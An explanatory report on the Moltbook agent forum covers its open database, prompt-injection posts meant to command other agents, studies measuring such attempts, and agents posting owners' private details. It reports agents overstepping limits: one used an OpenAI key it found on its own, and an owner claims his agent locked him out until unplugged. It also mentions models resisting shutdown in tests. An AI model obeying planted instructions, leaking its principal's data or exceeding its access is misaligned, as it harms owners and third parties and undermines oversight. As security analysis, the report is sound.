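The best-documented harm was to owners' privacy. Until 1 February, anyone who found a key in Moltbook's public code could read and change the site's database. In one study, about a third of the agents posted personal details about their owners. People also planted hundreds of posts meant to command other people's agents. None of the studies of the forum confirms that such a post made an agent hand over its owner's money or files, but few could have detected it.

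### The open database

On 31 January, 404 Media reported that an exposed database would let anyone take control of Moltbook's agents and post whatever they wanted. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had discovered the problem. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media checked the database and confirmed that the agents' API keys were accessible.

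Wiz found the same problem independently and published its account on 2 February. Its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that every visitor's browser downloaded. The key gave them access to about 4.75 million records.

| What was open | Amount | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' API keys | 1.5 million | Post and send messages as any agent |
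| Email addresses | 35,000 | Contact or identify people |
| Private conversations between agents | 4,060 | Read them, including OpenAI API keys that some agents had shared |
| Posts | All | Rewrite them |

Most of the email addresses belonged to people who had signed up for a planned product for developers, not to agents' owners. Wiz found 29,631 addresses on that sign-up list. There were only about 5,400 others, but the database listed around 17,000 owners, so many owners probably had no address on file.

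Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 Greenwich time on 31 January. Moltbook secured the API keys and owners' records at 23:29 and the private messages at 00:13. At 00:31 the researchers found they could still change posts and proved it by rewriting one. Moltbook blocked this at 00:44, before they could restore the original text. It closed the last open tables at 01:00, just under three hours after the report.

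Moltbook reset all API keys, which made any stolen copies useless on the forum. The reset couldn't protect the OpenAI keys in the private messages, because only their owners could cancel those keys. Wiz's timeline supports the later of the two possible dates for the shutdown, because if the forum had gone offline at 17:35 on 31 January, it would already have been down for seven hours when Wiz edited the post.

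Wiz deleted the data it had accessed and doesn't report any misuse by others. The lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that none occurred, because Wiz doesn't describe a search of the access logs, and a thief could have copied the keys without posting anything.

### Why the access rules were missing

Schlicht said he had "vibe-coded" Moltbook, leaving the code to an AI. The site kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. Supabase lets a visitor's browser request data using a public key. Row level security protects the data with rules about who may read or change each row of a table. For example, the rules might let everyone read a post but only its author edit it. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the public key could access the whole database.

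A developer can easily overlook this because pages load and agents can post without the rules, and nothing looks wrong until someone tries to read data they shouldn't be able to see. An AI agent asked to build a forum can therefore deliver everything its owner requested and still leave the database open. Wiz wrote at the time that AI tools didn't yet account for access controls on a developer's behalf. Human programmers make the same mistake, but Schlicht was less likely to catch it in code he hadn't written.

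### How a post can act as an order

A model receives other agents' posts in the same context as its owner's messages, so it can mistake an order in a post for an instruction to follow. Security researchers call planting such orders prompt injection. OpenClaw runs the resulting command with whatever access the owner has granted, so an agent with access to mail and files could send a private document to a stranger.

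Moltbook's agents were especially vulnerable because they read and answered strangers' posts, usually with nobody watching. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in *Lessons from Moltbook* that one malicious post could therefore spread through the whole network. While the database was open, an outsider could also have added an instruction to a popular post that thousands of agents were reading.

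Fortune (2026) quotes Willison calling Moltbook his "current pick" for the project most likely to end in a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle that exploded in 1986 after safety warnings were ignored.

### How common the attempts were

The most-cited count comes from Riegler and Gautam (2026), two researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, they found instructions aimed at AI readers in 506 of 19,802 posts from the first 72 hours, or 2.6 percent. Sixty of these posts came from thehackerman, one of the two accounts behind the floods of 31 January, and asked agents for upvotes and follows. An account named AdolfHitler wrote 17 of the 28 comments containing commands for agents to run. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says people had "instructed" thehackerman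 and AdolfHitler to behave this way.

Other studies used broader or different definitions.

| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | Instructions aimed at AI readers | 2.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments | Seven types of attack | 3.3% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | Scams, theft of credentials, harmful commands | 1.5% |
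| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2.5 million posts and comments | Scams, privacy leaks, instructions for abuse | 7.2% |

The last two rows use nearly the same definition of malicious content, but their figures differ by a factor of five. 10a Labs had a security expert review the posts its classifier flagged. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled each item by its similarity to examples that people had classified, and this method labelled nearly half of all economic content malicious. It may have counted a lot of ordinary cryptocurrency promotion as malicious, but their sample also included comments and covered a longer period, which could explain some of the difference.

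Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts scored six times as high as other posts on average, and conclude that Moltbook's ranking system rewarded attacks. But four posts urging agents to break free together had about 2.77 million upvotes, far more than the number of active agents could have cast. The study found 15,915 attacks, so even if every one was a post, these four received more than half of the upvotes on attack posts. Three of the four came from accounts that also flooded the forum with comments. Someone had probably inflated the votes, so the average is weak evidence of what agents liked.

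### Did any of the attempts work?

Riegler and Gautam call the manipulation techniques "effective", but they counted posts and didn't measure what agents did after reading them. 10a Labs says it didn't try to measure whether any agents were compromised.

Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9 percent of replies to attack posts as compliant, 7.5 percent as defensive and 17.0 percent as philosophical discussion. They argue that training agents to be thoughtful makes them easier to attack, but an agent can discuss a manifesto without obeying it. Even a compliant reply shows only that the agent said it would comply.

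The best evidence that posts could direct agents comes from a test by the security company Zenity Labs. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how researchers published posts containing a harmless link and recorded who opened it. In under a week, they logged more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. In the company's own trials, agents mostly ignored crude orders and were more likely to respond to posts that read like normal discussion.

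This shows that strangers could get many agents to visit a page of their choosing. It doesn't show that the same agents would have sent money or deleted files, because opening links is ordinary on a forum. An internet address doesn't necessarily correspond to one agent, and Zenity doesn't explain how it excluded people and other programs that might have opened the links. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in making the risk look large.

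Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes real attempts to make agents transfer cryptocurrency, but says their success "has not yet been verified". The nearest thing to a confirmed effect on owners' computers came from the Church of Molt's installation command, which replaced agents' personality files. Some owners may have wanted their agents to join, though, and nobody has reported further damage from the command.

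### Risky advice and objections

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, asked how often agents urged one another to act and whether others objected. They studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. For each post, they calculated an Action-Inducing Risk Score:

score = number of words or phrases urging action / total number of words.

The list of terms used to score posts included "run", "use", "should", "must" and "how to". Any post that scored above zero counted as action-inducing, and 7,173 posts (18.4 percent) did.

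The score is the share of a post's words that are on the list, so despite its name it doesn't measure risk. The four-word post "Agents should rest more" contains one listed word and scores 0.25, while a 200-word post with a single instruction to run a harmful program scores 0.005. Both count as action-inducing, but the harmless post scores 50 times higher. The 18.4 percent is the share of posts that contained listed words, and the share that gave dangerous advice was probably much smaller.

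Manik and Wang also searched the comments for warnings such as "unsafe", "risky" and "don't do this". Most comments contained neither a warning nor clear approval, and approval was more common than warnings. Warnings made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than to other posts. Manik and Wang show this difference in a chart but don't give the percentages in the text. They also call it significant without describing a statistical test.

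Manik and Wang call these warnings "norm enforcement", but an objection alone doesn't show that agents enforced a norm. Showing enforcement would require evidence of a rule many agents shared and some consequence for breaking it, or at least evidence that objections changed behavior. A language model may warn about a risky command only because it was trained to be cautious. The word search could also count a reply that agreed with a post's own warning. Manik and Wang had no data on whether posters withdrew their advice or other agents avoided following it.

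Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no sign of penalties for harmful content. Of 6.7 million comments, only 1,084 had received a downvote. The ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Zenity found agents warning others about specific attacks, so the researchers' conclusion that no agent flagged harmful content is too strong. Such warnings could have helped, as they did in Vaid's experiments on cheating, but nobody measured their effect on Moltbook.

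### What agents revealed about their owners

Luo and colleagues found that 3,685 of 10,659 agents, or 34.6 percent, had posted at least one private detail about their owner. They had Anthropic's Claude Haiku search each of the agents' 44,588 posts for information about the owner's health, finances, location, work, habits or relationships. They then discarded anything already in the agent's public profile.

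To check the model, two of the researchers read 600 of the posts it had flagged. Of the high-confidence flags, 12 percent were false alarms, compared with 41.1 percent of the lower-confidence ones. The study therefore counts only the 6,220 high-confidence posts. The researchers also read 361 posts the model hadn't flagged and found six disclosures it had missed. Applying these error rates to all the posts suggests that about 8,000, or 18 percent, contained personal details, so the study's figure of 14.0 percent is probably low.

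| Type of detail | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Work | 27.3% |
| Location | 12.1% |
| Relationships | 6.1% |
| Habits | 4.6% |
| Finances | 4.0% |
| Health | 1.0% |

Most of these disclosures were about work, such as an agent mentioning that it helped its owner develop Android apps. Some were much more serious. One agent listed its owner's medical conditions, and another wrote that courts had seized its owner's bank accounts. Every agent in the study had a public link to its owner's X account, so readers could easily connect these details to a particular person.

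The researchers didn't verify that the details were true. Agents on Moltbook invented some of their anecdotes, and a false story about an owner's debts would count as a disclosure. (It could still embarrass the owner.)

It is also unclear how many disclosures were accidental. Luo and colleagues note that 47.4 percent of the disclosing posts were negative or mocking about the owner, and they consider this hard to explain if owners had planned the posts. But complaints about "my human" were a popular genre, and an owner could have asked for one as a joke. A joke is a less likely explanation for the more serious disclosures, which may have happened because agents had private material in their context by default.

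Agents that wrote more like their owners were slightly more likely to reveal something, with the chance rising 1.32 percentage points for each standard deviation of similarity. The number of posts seems to have mattered more, since 47.9 percent of agents with at least five posts had revealed something.

### Passwords and keys in public posts

Zerhoudi and colleagues searched Moltbook's public posts and comments for text that looked like passwords, keys and other sensitive data. They found 67 apparent passwords, 1,237 different email addresses and 26 apparent keys for online services, including Amazon's cloud, GitHub and the payment company Stripe.

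The team couldn't confirm that any of the credentials worked. Some were several days old when the team tested them, so their owners might already have cancelled them. Others didn't come with enough information to test them. An agent could also have invented a key or copied one from an example.

Zhang and colleagues found 572 pieces of text resembling API keys in only nine days of data, which suggests the two searches used very different patterns. A broad search can pick up placeholders, so the higher number doesn't necessarily mean more real leaks.

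### Malicious skills and the MOLT token

OpenClaw users faced a more direct danger from the scripts that come with some skills. According to Fortune, the security group OpenSourceMalware found 14 skills uploaded to ClawHub within days that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools but infected computers. One reached ClawHub's front page and tricked people into pasting a command that downloaded software to steal their data or cryptocurrency. These skills were on ClawHub, not Moltbook, but 10a Labs found Moltbook posts urging agents to install untrusted skills.

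People could also lose money on MOLT, a cryptocurrency token named after the forum's lobster theme. Its price rose by about 1,800 percent around the launch, to about 19 times its starting price, so anyone who bought at the peak would lose about 95 percent if it fell back to that starting price. The rise alone doesn't show how much buyers lost or whether agents' posts caused the increase.

Riegler and Gautam found several other token launches on the forum and 198 posts with signs of a pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters talk up a token and then sell their own holdings. Zerhoudi and colleagues found thousands of active cryptocurrency addresses in the posts. In a small sample they checked, several transactions had taken place well before the posts appeared, so the posts couldn't have caused them.

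When Steinberger announced the new name OpenClaw in late January, he reported 34 security-related changes to the code and warned that prompt injection remained unsolved across the industry. In February, OpenClaw began checking skills on ClawHub with VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. These scans can catch harmful programs, but they are less likely to catch a skill that tells the agent in ordinary language to do something harmful.

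## How did observers interpret the episode, and how do their readings fare?

The claims that AI was starting to escape human control and that nothing happened on Moltbook without a person directing it were the most confident readings, and they have fared worst. Warnings about larger networks of more capable agents have held up better, though the best evidence for them comes from later experiments, not from the forum. Most well-known observers took their positions within ten days of the launch, before most studies of Moltbook's data appeared.

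### A step towards runaway AI

On 30 January, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI and later ran AI at Tesla, wrote on X that Moltbook was "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have ...". A takeoff is a sudden, rapid rise in AI's abilities. He said the agents were "self-organizing" and even discussing how to speak privately. Platformer reported that the screenshots he was quoting were fake.

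Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, went further. As Ma (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, an investor named Bill Lee posted that Friday, "We're in the singularity", and Musk replied, "Yeah." On Saturday Musk responded to Karpathy with "Just the very early stages of the singularity." The singularity usually means a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control and goes on improving itself. (The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses the word for a merger of human and artificial intelligence, which he expects by 2045.)

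Musk elaborated only by saying that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. *welcome to moltbook* quotes a better argument for this reading, which is that people have achieved far more in the last few centuries because they became better connected, not because individuals got smarter. By this argument, the first superintelligence might be a network of fairly ordinary agents, and it could develop much faster than human society did. The columnist Ross Douthat raised the darker possibility that a group of moderately capable AIs could radicalize one another and try to act together against people.

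Both arguments depend on agents building on one another's ideas, but the studies of Moltbook found little sign that they did. Posts hostile to humans also became rarer after the shutdown, the opposite of what Douthat feared.

Karpathy had qualified his enthusiasm by late Friday, probably before Musk responded to him. In a second, much longer post, he agreed that Moltbook was "a dumpster fire". Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, quotes his advice against running the software on one's own computer. Karpathy said he had tried it only in an isolated environment, and "even then I was scared".

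Karpathy used the rest of his post to defend his interest in Moltbook. He wrote that nobody had ever seen so many agents (150,000 at the time) connected through a lasting, shared place to write, each with its own data, knowledge and tools. He thought people disagreed about Moltbook mainly because some looked at the current state of the technology and others at how fast it was improving. He doubted that a coordinated "skynet" was forming, but he thought text might spread between agents like a virus, tricks for getting around models' safety training might become more powerful, and many agents might start acting alike, as hijacked computers do.

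Futurism reported that Karpathy admitted he might have been "overhyping" the platform, but in the other half of that sentence he wrote that he was "not overhyping large networks of autonomous LLM agents in principle". He had largely dropped his claim about what the agents were doing but kept his claim about what such a network might become.

Most of the 150,000 agents were silent accounts, but Karpathy's guesses about what could spread were more accurate. The Church of Molt's text got into agents' personality files, and cheating spread readily in Vaid's experiments. Because Vaid designed the setting, the experiments support Karpathy's point about networks in principle more than his first impression of Moltbook.

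### Theatre

On 6 February Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review called Moltbook "peak AI theater". Heaven argued that people posing as bots had written many of the viral comments, and that even the posts bots did write were "more puppetry than autonomy", because people had created and verified the accounts and told the bots how to behave. A month later the security expert Bruce Schneier recommended the article and quoted this argument in *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026).

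Others reached similar conclusions by looking at the technology. Binns (2026), in *OpenClaw and Moltbook*, asked whether the forum showed an emerging culture among agents and answered "Probably not". The agents were summarizing their work, writing social media posts and replying to them, all things people already used language models to do. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 was harsher, declaring that "Everything about Moltbook is hype". It described agents as ordinary software that lets a language model's output start other programs, and accused enthusiasts of reading sentience into that software.

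A person set up each agent or script, but by default nobody has to request or approve an OpenClaw agent's posts. Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which develops agent systems for businesses, was therefore wrong about OpenClaw's default behavior when he said, also in Heaven's article, that "nothing happens without explicit human direction", from setup to publishing.

Scott Alexander had argued the opposite in Astral Codex Ten on 30 January, saying that there were too many comments, arriving too quickly, for people to have typed them all. This rules out people typing every comment, but not human control, because people also ran scripts, which fit the puppet comparison best. How often people gave orders to ordinary agents remains unknown.

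In *welcome to moltbook*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offered a more careful version. He thought that most of the forum was real, but that the more viral a post was, the more likely someone had faked or engineered it. This fits what Harlan Stewart found when he traced popular screenshots. It also explains why people who knew Moltbook from X could disagree so strongly with people who had read the forum.

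Steinberger worried about Moltbook's audience, and wrote on X that the messages he was getting had convinced him that "AI psychosis is a thing". The term refers to delusions that people develop or deepen through conversations with AI. Pretend rebellion on the forum could harm people in this way even if no agent carried out a threat.

### Slop from stronger agents

Simon Willison called Moltbook "the most interesting place on the internet right now" on 30 January. By 2 February he had told the New York Times that "most of it is complete slop". His original post had already called much of the writing science fiction slop, so he hadn't really changed his mind. He had also seen bots behave like this before. In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, Willison recalls that the newspaper asked him to confirm that he was "intrigued" by the bots' conversations, and that he suggested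 "entertained" instead.

He also told the paper that agents had become significantly more powerful over the past few months and that people really wanted such assistants. These claims are compatible because they rest on different evidence. A chatbot could have written the posts about consciousness. The signs of greater ability came from what OpenClaw did for its owners, such as negotiating with several dealers by email to buy a car. In another case, an agent received a voice message it couldn't read, so it converted the recording to another format, found an OpenAI API key and used it to get a transcript.

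Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, agreed with Willison about the posts. He told Huamani that a model ordered to post on Moltbook would write something like a Reddit comment full of science fiction clichés. In the same article, Matt Seitz of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said the posts mattered less than the fact that agents were reaching ordinary users.

The later studies support the word "most", given how many posts were token-minting messages or copies. Willison's forecast that people would take bigger and bigger risks with agents "until something terrible happens" is harder to judge, because he gave no date and didn't specify what would count. The exposed database and the malicious skills were serious, but none of the studies of Moltbook confirms a disaster on the scale he seems to have meant.

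### Between imitation and the real thing

Alexander thought it was hard even to say what "real" would mean here. In his first essay he wrote that Moltbook straddled the line between AIs imitating a social network and AIs having one, like "a perfectly bent mirror where everyone can see what they want". In his second, published in Astral Codex Ten on 2 February, he explained why the line is hard to draw:

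1. Nobody may ever find out whether the agents are conscious, and the answer has no effect on the world, so he sets the question aside.
2. Observers can still apply his two tests, real causes and real effects.
3. On one theory of language models, everything they do is role-play. ChatGPT plays the part of a helpful assistant when someone asks for a pasta recipe, but the person still gets the recipe.
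4. If a performance has the same causes and effects as the real thing, calling it a performance makes no practical difference.
5. Whether Moltbook is real therefore depends on what its agents do, and the answer can change as they become more capable.

The first step of Alexander's argument is the easiest to dispute, because if an agent could suffer, that would matter morally even if it had no observable effect. He accepts that the question is important but leaves it to philosophers, so he discusses what agents can do to the world without addressing what people owe them.

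His verdict was "not too real yet", because the agents had abandoned so many projects. His first essay had been more enthusiastic, calling the agents' writing the work of "a bizarre and beautiful new lifeform". He had also become more suspicious of owners. On 30 January he was willing to believe that an agent had started the Church of Molt by itself, if its owner was telling the truth. Three days later he guessed that the projects that lasted mostly depended on human guidance, a fixed prompt or unusual software, though he admitted he had no conclusive evidence.

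One of his exceptions is a possible case of lasting influence. AI-Noon, the agent that reminds its owner's family to pray, often discussed Islamic thought. eudaemon_0 picked up the distinction between *ikhlas*, or sincerity, and *riya*, or doing good for show, and began mentioning it everywhere. Alexander guessed that eudaemon_0's messaging app kept AI-Noon's messages permanently in its context. That would fit Vaid's later finding that influence lasted better within a single conversation.

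Alexander also asked whether agents could organize against spammers and whether the wittiest would gain lasting status. The answer to both seems to be no, since the minting messages kept coming and Li, Li and Zhou found no lasting leaders. But there was at least one small real effect. An agent offered others a dollar in cryptocurrency to review a product and post about it, and at least one seems to have done the work and received the money.

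He expected the verdict to change. The length of task that models could handle, about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5, was doubling every five months and at that rate would reach about 16 hours by early December. If this limit had held the agents back, they should have become better at sustaining projects during the year. Moltbook is now a poor place to check, because most of its agents left long before December.

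Alexander said he would be more inclined to call Moltbook real if the strike planned for 1 March took place, even on a small scale, though the forum's public data wouldn't have shown it. He thought it more likely that someone at a leading AI company would become alarmed and cut off OpenClaw's access to its models, or retrain Claude not to play such games. Nobody had cut off Claude completely by spring, when the Columbia researchers ran OpenClaw agents on Claude Opus 4.7 and posted to Moltbook. OpenAI had shown no such alarm and had hired Steinberger.

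### What more evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. An owner's saved transcripts would normally show whether the owner ordered a post or the agent wrote it on a routine visit. Whether agents affected one another is also a factual question, and researchers have partly answered it.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. If everyone accepted that an unprompted agent wrote a manifesto because its training data contained similar stories, a sceptic could conclude that the manifesto meant nothing, while someone worried about AI could reply that a capable agent might act out the same story. The technologist Perry Metzger told the New York Times that people were "seeing what they expect to see", as in a Rorschach test. That describes these disagreements well, but it wrongly suggests that disputes about the facts are also a matter of taste.

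The account named after Sam Altman involved both kinds. Its owner said the agent had acted by itself, locked him out of his accounts, and stopped only when a friend unplugged the small computer it ran on. The AI safety advocate Kat Woods saw the story as an example of what researchers had long warned about and as a reason to pause AI development. Alexander disbelieved it, partly because no other OpenClaw agent had shown close to that much initiative. Mowshowitz guessed it was a joke that got out of hand.

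Mowshowitz argued that something like the reported computer incident would eventually happen by accident anyway, and Woods found the story plausible because models had resisted shutdown in safety tests. Both would probably have held much the same view of AI if the story had been false. That is reasonable, but it means their case depends on the earlier tests, and the Moltbook account adds little to it.

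### A warning about later systems

Several observers accepted that the agents were mostly pretending and worried anyway. In *MoltBook Is A Warning* (6 February 2026), Kantrowitz wrote that the forum was "mostly roleplaying this time". He worried about what would happen when agents that could shop, send email and run programs met in large numbers. Elia Zaitsev of the security company CrowdStrike told him that one flawed instruction could spread through a group of agents in seconds, faster than people could intervene. Kantrowitz also argued that forums like Reddit reward anger and shock, which are bad habits to encourage in machines. His last point was that thousands of people had connected their agents despite the risks, so caution among users wouldn't be much protection.

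Vaid's experiments support the worry about spreading, and Wiz's count of owners supports the worry about careless users. But the argument about anger doesn't fit Moltbook, where angry posts were rare and votes seem to have had little effect on what agents wrote.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, made the security argument before Wiz published its findings. In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, he called the program "a weaponized aerosol" because it works with its owner's full access and bypasses the barriers that normally separate applications. He advised people not to use OpenClaw, or even type a password on a friend's computer that had it installed. In a version for UnHerd, he also doubted that language models could ever be the basis for trustworthy agents. Moltbook's failures can't establish that they couldn't, because missing access rules exposed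 the database, which would have been just as open if people had written every post.

Transformer's *Moltbook isn’t an AI zoo. It’s an unsecured AI biolab* compared the forum to a badly secured virology laboratory, where visitors endanger themselves and can also infect people who never went in. For example, an attacker who takes over an agent might read emails from people who don't know that the recipient uses one. The article asked whether the attacker, the careless owner or the AI company should be responsible in such cases. In March, Moltbook's new terms made users responsible for their agents.

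Safety researchers were alarmed in different ways. Stewart, who had exposed the dubious screenshots, works for an institute that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous. He told Huamani that autonomous agents were "not science fiction" and that companies were making quick progress towards much more powerful ones. Mowshowitz welcomed Moltbook as a useful experiment, since the agents were still weak and most of the damage would fall on people who had chosen to take part. His view was reasonable, but people who had not volunteered were also at risk, as the virology comparison shows.

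Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Moltbook the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with the messiness of the real world. According to Platformer, he predicted that agents would trade cryptocurrency with one another, pay people to do tasks, and coordinate their posts to influence the models later trained on them. The dollar payments were a step toward the first prediction. For the second, someone had set up a marketplace where agents could hire people, but when Alexander looked on 2 February, no agents or people were taking part. Clark also imagined people sending their own agents into such forums as "emissaries" and having to keep them from being "swayed" by the other agents. Luo and colleagues' results suggest a more basic problem, since about a third of the agents they studied had revealed something private about the people they represented.

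### A fad on top of a lasting technology

Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman dismisses Moltbook as likely fad* (2026) reported Sam Altman's remarks on 3 February at a conference held by the networking company Cisco in San Francisco. The Jerusalem Post, which quotes him more fully, has him saying, "Moltbook maybe (is a passing fad) but OpenClaw is not." He argued that a model's ability to write code becomes much more powerful when combined with general computer use, and that this combination was "here to stay". Mike Krieger of Anthropic, speaking at the same event, was more cautious and said most people weren't ready to give AI full control of their computers.

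Altman had a commercial interest in this view, since OpenAI sells agents, and twelve days later he announced that Steinberger was joining the company. But he was mostly right. Moltbook's weekly active agents fell by more than 90%, while OpenClaw kept its users' attention for longer. In mid-March, Cisco (2026) put OpenClaw's GitHub stars at 180,000, up from the roughly 100,000 Steinberger had reported in late January. Stars show interest rather than regular use, so they are only rough evidence that people kept their agents running. OpenClaw's developers were still reworking it later in the year.

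Marcus had expected less of OpenClaw, which he compared to AutoGPT, a 2023 program that also let a language model use the internet and write code. AutoGPT was popular for a few weeks, but it got stuck in loops and cost too much to run, and people had largely forgotten it by the end of that year. He predicted that OpenClaw would have only "(slightly) more staying power". It lasted at least somewhat longer than he predicted, since Lai and colleagues were still interviewing owners with active agents in July and August.

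"Fad" is slightly too strong for Moltbook as well, since the site was still receiving about 10,000 posts a day in October. Casey Newton of Platformer also doubted that it would last, but expected the same behaviour to return elsewhere as agents improved. Meta bought the site in March. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said in February that he didn't find the forum particularly interesting, though he enjoyed the idea of people sneaking in disguised as bots.

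### From wonder to "staged"

The first press reports, around 30 January, treated Moltbook mainly as a curiosity where people could watch machines talk. By Monday 2 February, alarm and backlash were appearing in the press at the same time. That morning Fortune published Ma's article, with a headline that cited Musk on the singularity. Less than three hours later it published Roytburg's, which called the forum "mostly just a hall of mirrors".

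Roytburg cited Wiz's finding of 88 agents per owner to argue that the vast majority of the agents were "not autonomous at all". That doesn't follow, because one person can own many agents that each choose their own words. The sceptical coverage was right to doubt the headline figure of 1.5 million agents, but it could be as careless with the evidence as the excited coverage.

Headlines also changed more slowly than the articles under them. On 6 February, the headline on Huamani's Fortune article still referred to agents plotting "to overthrow humans", while a heading further down read "Skynet is not here, experts say". The Journal's story two days earlier was similarly mixed.

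When Meta bought the site in March, some reporters treated the question as settled. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* stated that people had exploited the site's weak security to stage some of the most viral moments, including an agent's call for a secret language. Stewart's findings do cast doubt on the posts about private communication, but the people he found promoting messaging apps could have used their own agents without breaking into anyone else's. *The Moltbook Illusion* rates the origin of the secret-language posts as unclear.

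In a story about the sale that Fortune published on 11 March, the Associated Press still called Moltbook a social network "built exclusively for artificial intelligence agents". Schlicht had intended it for agents only, but Reece Rogers of Wired had posted there himself five weeks earlier.
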